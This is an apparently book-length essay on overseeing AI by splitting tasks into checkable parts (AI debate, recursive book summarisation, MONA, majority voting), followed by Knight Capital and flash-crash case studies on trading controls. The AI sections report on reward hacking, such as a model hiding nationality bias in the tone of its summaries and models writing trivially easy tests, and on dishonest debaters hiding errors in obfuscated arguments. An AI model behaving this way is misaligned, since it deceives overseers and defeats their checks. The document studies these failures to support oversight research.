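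One researcher's notes on the proposal describe a harder case, in which a catastrophe has 100 preconditions, each harmless without the others, and an AI system brings them about one at a time. Christiano's definition measures the loss from a decision by assuming that the system behaves well from then on. A well-behaved system would never take the last step, so the first 99 steps count as almost no loss and the hundredth counts as the whole catastrophe. The situation is therefore not low-stakes, even though all 100 steps may look equally minor in the log. The "worst loss per decision" in the formula has to be the worst loss given everything the system has already done.

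Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute try to design a low-stakes use of a powerful AI system. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The staff then reset the data centre, which limits how many harmful actions the agent can string together. Training continues throughout, to keep the share of bad answers below a limit that the company has shown it can tolerate. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can argue convincingly yet that such a setup is safe. One obstacle is that a model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knows how to rule this out.

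### Dividing a question into parts

Retraining also needs someone who can tell good work from bad, but some work is too long or difficult for a person to judge as a whole. Task decomposition divides such work into parts that a person can check, then combines the results into an answer to the original question. Parts that are still too difficult can be divided again.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged over 100,000 words, far more than the model could read at once. A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised them one by one. The program then joined the summaries into groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. The program and the model repeated this step until one summary was left.

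People supervised the training by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two summaries written by the model. They compared each summary only with the text the model had summarized, either a passage of the book or a group of shorter summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Judgements of whole-book summaries from people who had read the books would have cost more than 50 times as much each.

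For the final test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads and had two people read each book and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5, a score that human summaries sometimes received too. But on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries of whole books also scored well below its work on any of the separate steps, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next.

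The model made some mistakes because it lacked context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Working in steps lets a person trace an error like this through the summaries to the original passage.

Other omissions leave no such trail. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small details scattered over many chapters suggest a growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to belong in a summary of its chapter, so a reviewer could correctly approve every chapter summary even though the final summary misses a major theme of the book.

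### When every step looks sound

Unlike the summary work, in which nobody was trying to deceive the judges, AI debate is meant to work even when one of the systems is dishonest. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this form of decomposition in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and break their disagreement into smaller and smaller claims, following only one branch, until they reach a claim that a person can settle. If an answer is wrong, the argument for it must contain an error, and the honest debater should be able to lead the judge to it.

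Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to some software. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by going through its calculation, and the second disputes what happens when the function calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

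*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

In their simplest example, a quick test can show that a very large number is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers, without revealing those numbers. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and that may take more computing power than either side has. The dishonest debater can then divide each range into smaller ones, and almost every range the judge examines will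 in fact contain no factor.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for arguing dishonestly in a debate. The debater supports the wrong answer with a related claim that has about an even chance of being true, and keeps supporting each new claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

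Random checks work much less well here than they do for loans. A lender who misses one bad loan in 1,000 loses only the money from that loan, but one wrong step can make a whole argument fail. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and one is wrong. A judge who checks 299 steps at random has only a 30% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance.

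Judges can't distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest ones are long too. In two honest arguments about physics, Barnes and Christiano wrote out about 30 claims before expanding half of either argument. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win. They concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

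### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a new kind of debate. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that part until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it gets the direction wrong.

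Suppose the prover divides a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 75% chance of being true. The prover picks one part and bets that this estimate is too low, and a person then judges that part. The prover gains 25 points three times out of four and loses 75 points the fourth time, so on average it gains nothing. To gain on average, it has to know where the error is, whereas under the old rules it could win because its opponent couldn't find the error.

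The main theorem shows that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can do well enough on average to stop a dishonest prover from gaining an advantage. It also shows that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of error, there is therefore at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong, however the errors are correlated. But in an argument with 100 steps that all have to be true, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the argument certain to fail, if exactly one step is wrong each time.

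This protection means the judge will reject some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the debate provides no way to distinguish a correct but delicate argument from an obfuscated one. Their method also requires much more computation if the prover divides a claim into many parts at once. Going from four parts to eight multiplies their upper limit on the computation the estimator needs by about 8,000, so the prover has to divide each claim into only a few parts at a time.

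The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026. The corrected theorem is about idealised debaters and doesn't show that real models will learn to debate this way. Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate helps judges when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but it has not so far shown the same benefit when the debaters have little or no such advantage.

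### Rewarding one step at a time

Splitting can also change what a system learns to do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to high scores, even if the scores come much later. The system may therefore learn to prepare for cheating in one step and cheat in another, which researchers call multi-step reward hacking. A reviewer who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong.

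*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive for such plans by training each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The step gets no credit for what actually happens afterwards. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

One of their experiments resembles the lender's problem. A model from Google's Gemini family read an invented loan application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. It then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised the first for mentioning nationality.

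With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but still used it to make decisions. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's summary described these finances favourably when the teacher was Welsh, but when only the nationality was changed to English, it warned that the teacher had very little disposable income. The model then based its decision on the tone of the summary. Either summary would look reasonable to a person who saw only that one. The researchers found the pattern by changing the nationality and comparing the decisions.

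With MONA, the model made roughly the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality no longer affected its decisions. Writing a biased summary didn't raise the model's score, because the summary's score didn't depend on whether the later decision succeeded.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which let it score well with bad code. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better programs, judged by tests it had not written. In a third experiment, a simple simulated agent earned points for pushing a box into a hole. Ordinary training taught it to block a camera with one box so that it could score twice, but training with MONA did not.

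A system trained with MONA also can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer scoring that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the risks from those systems were still too limited to justify a loss of performance.

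MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains a list of the expected test answers. Its protection fails if the overseer's judgement depends on results. When the researchers scored each loan summary by how well an unchanging copy of the model made the decision from it, the model went back to signalling nationality. *MONA* leaves open how much such dependence is safe. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the original result in the camera experiment and provides tools for testing overseers that learn what to approve.

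The paper also recommends making each step the largest unit that developers can evaluate accurately. In larger steps, cheating can go unnoticed. With smaller steps, the overseer has to judge fragments whose purpose may be hard to see.

### Experiments with models and people

Splitting works very well when each step has a right answer and doing every step correctly guarantees the right result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 moves without an error.

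Their system asks a fresh copy of the model for each move and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the worst case is that all the wrong answers agree with each other, the vote gives the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, the system has about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error with a lead of three votes, and about a 99% chance with a lead of four. The actual system made every move correctly, using fairly small and cheap models.

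The calculation assumes the votes are independent and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model has a consistent misconception about a certain move, more votes only make the mistake more likely to win. The team therefore threw out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because these often came with errors in reasoning. They also defined in advance what counted as a step. The lender can't rely on this method, because the harm in its case comes from 120,000 credit increases that might each be reasonable.

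Human judges benefit less consistently. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into an average of about nine parts. The model answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the others, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required looking up facts, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very difficult academic questions, but it fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight subjects and the participants weren't experts.

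Dividing the questions made no difference on any of the three sets about deception. Xu and colleagues found out why by reading the parts. For example, when people had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model divided up the gardening advice. None of the parts was about deception, so people could answer every one correctly without learning whether the AI was being deceptive. The *SEAM* reviewers who saw one page at a time had a similar problem.

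A larger experiment from October 2026 found that dividing a question can even make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. In one version, Google's Gemini divided each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and answered the remaining parts themselves.

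| Accuracy of human judges | Question undivided | Question divided by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong on its own | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Despite the overall improvement, people corrected Gemini's mistakes much less often after it had divided the question. This loss matters more for oversight, because people supervise AI partly to correct it when it is wrong. Without Gemini's help, they were right and Gemini was wrong on about 13% of all the questions, compared with about 8% with its help. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, 84.9% instead of 89.7%. The team did not design the comparison to isolate cause and effect, so it doesn't prove that the division itself caused the change.

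The most likely explanation is that people were mostly approving Gemini's answers. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank for people to answer. Shi and colleagues therefore tested a form of splitting in which the AI chooses the parts and usually answers them too. An independent reviewer who chose the parts might do better. The results also count against the claim, made in later discussion of Christiano's proposal, that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem. Retraining can correct a model's mistakes only if the people scoring its decisions recognise them.

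### Putting the answers back together

Even if people judge every part correctly, they still have to combine the judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that uses AI agents to find out whether its next model is safe. The agents produce many studies, and the company combines them into an estimate of the chance that the new model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

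Suppose ten studies all find the model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. The company can therefore be far too confident that the model is safe even if each study's uncertainty estimate is accurate. Studies by AI agents are especially likely to share errors, because the agents may be copies of one model.

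Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. They argue that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. Irving, who helped invent debate, is a co-author.

Their example also shows how low-stakes decisions can lead to a high-stakes one. The company could tolerate a mistake in almost any single study, since later research might correct it. It may not be able to tolerate releasing a dangerous model because of the studies' combined findings, and it can't rely on retraining if the harm comes before anyone finds the error. One remedy they suggest is to reduce the number of pieces by having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that someone who read only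 those could predict the findings of the rest. Human reviewers could then examine each one closely and would have fewer correlations to account for.

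## Knight Capital, 2012: four million small trades and no working total

Retraining or repairing a system limits the harm only if somebody stops the system in time. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares, had roughly 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. Senior staff could see an unusual position building as soon as the market opened. The program still made more than 4 million unwanted trades, and the firm lost over $460 million.

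The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated the firm and settled with it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Parent and child orders

A parent order is a customer's or trader's whole instruction to buy or sell, and child orders are the small orders a program sends to market to carry it out. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares, and one exchange has 300 for sale at a good price while another has 500. The program sends a child order to each and then looks elsewhere for the last 200. It has to count the shares it has bought for that customer so that it stops at 1,000.

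Knight routed orders with a high-speed program called SMARS, which alone accounted for 1% or more of trading in American listed shares. SMARS decided where to send each child order without human approval, so it relied on a running count of filled shares to stop the child orders from adding up to more than the original order.

### How the router lost count

The router once had a function called Power Peg, which stopped sending child orders when the count showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything activated it, but nothing did for seven years.

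In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no flag on orders that had once switched Power Peg on. On July 27, Knight began installing the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work. Setting the flag to "yes" now ran the new code on seven servers but still ran Power Peg on the eighth.

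When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

The defective code processed 212 parent orders and produced more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

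The average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about $115. A loss that size would not worry a large broker, but Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, and the losses added up to $460 million.

A reviewer who opened one child order would have seen a small trade in a stock that a customer had asked to trade. Some orders broke a rule on their own, because Knight marked short sales as ordinary sales and had not arranged to borrow the shares. But a reviewer would have needed to know what Knight owned at that moment to spot the mistake.

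The trades also affected other investors. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

### What each control measured

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its internal system for matching customers' orders, all before orders reached the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine, and the error arose only when the router split them.

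The router had a price limit. It stopped a child order from buying at more than 9.5% above the best offer when the parent order arrived, or from selling at more than 9.5% below the best bid. Because the limit checked only the price of each order, a program could buy 100 shares a million times within that range without breaching it. The limit also did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 parent orders.

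Knight did have a $2 million limit on the total position in its 33 Account, a holding account where its systems put trades they could not match to an unfilled parent order. On August 1 the unwanted trades piled up there, and the position eventually reached more than 3,000 times the limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

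The firm's main tool for watching risk, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened. It had no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so a person looking at the 33 Account had to remember that the maximum was $2 million. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate on the morning of the failure.

The earliest warning came at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. Some other pre-market orders for the new program had reached the router, and an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the opening, each reporting a rejected order. Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

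The most useful control would have been a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, which the SEC suggests and Knight lacked. If instructions for 1,000 shares go in and trades for 100,000 come out, a program can detect the fault without any information about Power Peg.

A hard limit on the firm's total position would have worked too. Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion. The table shows roughly what different limits would have saved, assuming the position grew evenly over the 45 minutes and the loss was proportional to its size.

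| Hard limit on total position | Time until orders stop | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

A firm of Knight's size could not have run its whole business under a $2 million limit, but even a limit 500 times as high would have prevented about 85% of the loss. The limit would have had to apply to the sum of the long and short positions. Subtracting one from the other would have shown a net position of only about $350 million.

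### Forty-five minutes of repairs

Knight had no written procedure for an incident like this, and its technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

One attempted repair made things worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, probably because they suspected the latest change. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, and flagged orders were still arriving, so removing the new code spread the fault from one server to all eight.

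The staff were trying to find out why the router was misbehaving, which is hard to do in a few minutes. The size of the position was reason enough to disconnect the router, and they could have looked for the cause afterwards.

### The market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule that required automatic limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, a brief collapse in American share prices. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

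The rule requires brokers to block any order that would push the total for a customer, or for the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also block erroneous orders by rejecting those that exceed suitable limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. They can apply the price and size limits to single orders or to orders over a short period.

Both checks have to work before an order reaches the market, so a screen that displays the position afterwards is not enough. Unfilled orders also count towards the total, although WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) explains that brokers may in appropriate cases use a risk model to discount them. Counting these orders matters for a fast router, because a broker with $1 billion of unfilled buy orders may own nothing yet and own $1 billion of shares a moment later. Knight's position limits for its trading groups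 ignored unfilled orders.

The SEC found that Knight had been violating its market access rule since at least July 14, 2011, when brokers first had to comply. Knight would therefore have been breaking the rule even if the technician had updated all eight servers. It had no automatic limit on its total exposure and no adequate check on orders leaving the router. Its written description of its controls and its reviews of them were also incomplete.

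Those reviews help explain why nobody noticed the gap. Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

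Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, according to the agency's press release (2013). Exchanges had started enforcing the rule earlier. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay* cites a Nasdaq case against the broker Jefferies in December 2011.

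### Later cases

Firms have continued to struggle with both parts of the rule. Liquidnet, which runs private trading venues, nearly always gave certain customers a limit of $1 billion, whatever their finances. Its systems also could not add a customer's new order to the earlier ones, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2025). A customer who had traded $900 million would have triggered an alert at $800 million, but could then have gone over the limit by trading another $125 million without a further alert or a block. Liquidnet knew about this problem by 2020 and fixed it in early 2023. Its records suggest that no customer went over the limit.

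Other cases concern soft limits, which only show a warning or pause an order until a person decides. A Citigroup trader overrode such warnings in 2022. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 fine for a firm that, until July 2025, had no adequate system for recording and reviewing its traders' overrides. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that the firm had also set one volume limit at five times a stock's average daily trading and later cut it to 30%.

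A case against UBS is especially relevant to splitting. Cboe, which operates several American exchanges, dates the settlement to August 5, 2026. According to Cboe's *In the Matter of UBS Securities LLC*, a customer asked UBS on March 7, 2025 to buy 100,000 warrants (rights to buy a company's shares later at a set price). Sellers were asking about $0.04 each, so the order was worth only about $4,100. But it was large compared with normal trading in the warrant, and a soft limit paused it. UBS staff reviewed and released it.

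A program then split the order into child orders and gave each one a maximum price based on the latest quotes. As the child orders went out, the lowest asking price kept rising, and the program gave later ones higher maximum prices. The price passed $4,500, an increase of about 11 million percent. The exchanges later cancelled every trade made at $0.04 or more during a four-minute period.

Each child order had a price limit, but the limit rose as earlier orders pushed up the price. Knight's 9.5% limit was better in this respect because it stayed tied to the price when the parent order arrived. UBS had a tool that would have fixed a final price for the whole order, but did not require staff to use it. UBS had also designed its system so that once a person released a paused order, its child orders skipped the router's later checks. A single approval of the parent order therefore removed the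 protection against errors in how the program carried it out.

UBS paid $15,000, plus another $15,000 in a related case at a sister exchange, without admitting or denying the violations. Fines this small are unlikely to persuade a large bank to rebuild its controls, though the risk of a loss like Knight's might.

### Was it a deployment failure?

It is fair to say that the August 1 error began as a software deployment failure. In its press release, the SEC named two "critical technology missteps": moving the code in 2005 and installing it incorrectly in 2012. According to the settlement, a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the whole event. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could also have revealed the fault.

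Copying code to one of eight servers looked like a routine task too minor for a second person to review, but a mistake could cost $460 million. A double-check would have been well worth the money. If it cost $500, Deming's rule would justify it whenever the chance of such a mistake was more than about 1 in 920,000.

The losses were enormous because nothing limited what the router could lose. With a working hard limit of $200 million on the firm's position, the same mistake would have cost about $14 million under the table's assumptions. Knight sent the unwanted orders because of an installation error, and kept sending them for 45 minutes because it lacked limits and a shutdown procedure.

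An earlier incident suggests that fixing the cause alone would not have been enough. In October 2011, a different trading desk at Knight accidentally generated real price quotes from weekend test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These changes were sensible, but none applied to the router. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that exact problem without asking whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system. Double-checking the router's installation would have been another narrow fix, whereas a limit on the firm's total position works whatever the cause.

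If a broker sets such a limit too low, it could cut off customers on a busy but normal morning, and a limit as high as Liquidnet's $1 billion may protect very little. Careful installation is therefore still worthwhile, because it reduces how often the limit is needed.

Splitting the orders hid the error, since anyone would have questioned a single $6.65 billion order, but it also gave Knight 45 minutes to stop partway. Knight already had the right kind of control in one of its trading groups, where its systems automatically shut down trading for certain strategies when losses went over a limit.

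## Two large sales cut into small orders: the 2010 flash crash and Citigroup in 2022

In May 2010 and again in May 2022, a person gave a program one very large order to sell, and the program cut it into slices as instructed. This differs from Knight, where nobody had asked for the trades that cost the firm $460 million. The 2010 seller wanted to sell the amount ordered but chose a method that sold it extremely fast. In 2022, a Citigroup trader typed the amount into the wrong box.

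### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour, an event now called the flash crash. Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis, CNNMoney (2010) reported. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $55,000 each and $4.1 billion in total. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company owned shares and sold the futures as a hedge, to reduce its losses if the market kept falling.

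Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. Donald Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* quotes the main passage of their report, which describes the program as selling "without regard to price or time", meaning that it had no minimum price and no minimum time in which to finish.

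The same company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading over the course of a day with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On May 6 it sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast.

A limit on total order size could not have distinguished between these two sales. The company changed the rule for dividing the order into slices. Market conditions also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the harm the rule caused.

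### How volume fed the selling

Selling 9% of the volume was less cautious than it sounds. A busy market usually has plenty of buyers, but volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so reselling the same contracts also raises it. Many of the program's first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose own programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of all trading, but reduced their combined holdings by only about 2,000 because they were reselling almost everything they bought. This trading counted toward volume, so the program sold faster.

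A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times, including the first sale. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

20,000 + 0.09 × m × V

If m is 1, volume settles at about 22,000 contracts a minute and the program sells about 2,000 of them. If m is 5, the program sells about 3,300 a minute, and if m is 10, it sells 18,000. Once m is above about 11, volume never settles, and the program keeps speeding up until it runs out of contracts or buyers. Real trading is messier, but the model shows that the 9% target limited the program's share of trading without limiting its speed.

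By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The standing offers to buy then covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace for the whole sale, the program would have filled those offers in about 17 seconds.

The fall had also spread to shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08.

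### The dispute over the cause

The SEC and CFTC staffs concluded that automated selling of a large order can trigger extreme price moves when a market is already under stress, especially if the program ignores prices. They also warned that high trading volume does not always mean high liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints this part of their report.

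CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected on October 1, the day after the report came out. It called the orders legitimate and pointed out that they reached the market in small quantities. The program had made more than half of its sales while the market was rising, and accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME added that other traders did not know the total size of the order.

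CME's figures fit the staffs' account better than its statement suggests. If the program had sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, it had just over half left to sell during the recovery. The program's rule would also produce a share below 5% if volume was rising quickly. When volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is 4.5% of the current minute's.

A share of all sales is also a poor measure of the pressure on prices, because many buyers were about to resell. A better measure is the number of contracts that needed a buyer who would keep them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) estimates this number from records of every E-mini trade over four days, by more than 15,000 accounts. It separates traders who sold clearly more than they bought over the day from those who did the opposite. During the fall, the sellers sold 33,944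 more contracts than the buyers bought. That gap was about the size of the program's 35,000 contracts.

The fast traders could not have absorbed the whole sale. The 16 accounts that the researchers classed as high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower traders who also bought to resell held at most 1,500. Arbitrageurs and similar traders took most of the rest, which helps explain how the fall reached the stock market.

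Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the fall in much the same way as on the three days before. An overseer who watched only those firms for unusual behaviour would have had little to report. The crash could come from the combined effect of programs that were each following their own rules. The study is not fully independent support for the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staffs' report drew on an early version of their analysis.

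Other research puts more weight on the connection between the futures and stock markets. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) reports that arbitrage between the two broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the program sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown. This made the sale very costly for the fund company. A program with a price limit might have stopped selling at that point.

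In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, to push prices down. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's claim that this "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but his plea does not establish how much they affected the market on May 6. *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports that the economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash. They blamed market conditions together with a large sale carried out in a disruptive way. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market was not the cause.

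In *Crash Cart* (2010), the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, but some causes were easier to change than others. The fund company had no control over the European debt crisis, but whoever set up the sale could have given the program a minimum price or a maximum speed.

### Trading pauses

At 2:45:28, CME's system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a chosen level, would otherwise move the price too far. The limit for the E-mini was 6 index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

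CME credits the pause with bringing buyers back, and the timing supports this, though a single event can't prove it. The fund company's program kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts during the recovery, when there were enough buyers for its selling to do much less harm.

The American stock market also had market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, but none took effect on May 6, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes. No rule then paused a single stock on every exchange at once. CME Group called for such a rule that month, and for every trading venue to adopt pauses like CME's own. Without these measures, a share that stops trading on one exchange can keep falling on another.

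Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a way to pause trading in individual stocks. Under a trial programme that began in June 2010, a large company's shares stopped trading for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing this with a system called limit up-limit down. It prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price, and pauses the stock if trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

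The exchanges made the market-wide breakers more sensitive in the same year. The first threshold had been a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. Under the new rules, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7% from the previous day's close, stopped again at 13%, and ended for the day at 20%. A 7% fall halted trading four times in March 2020.

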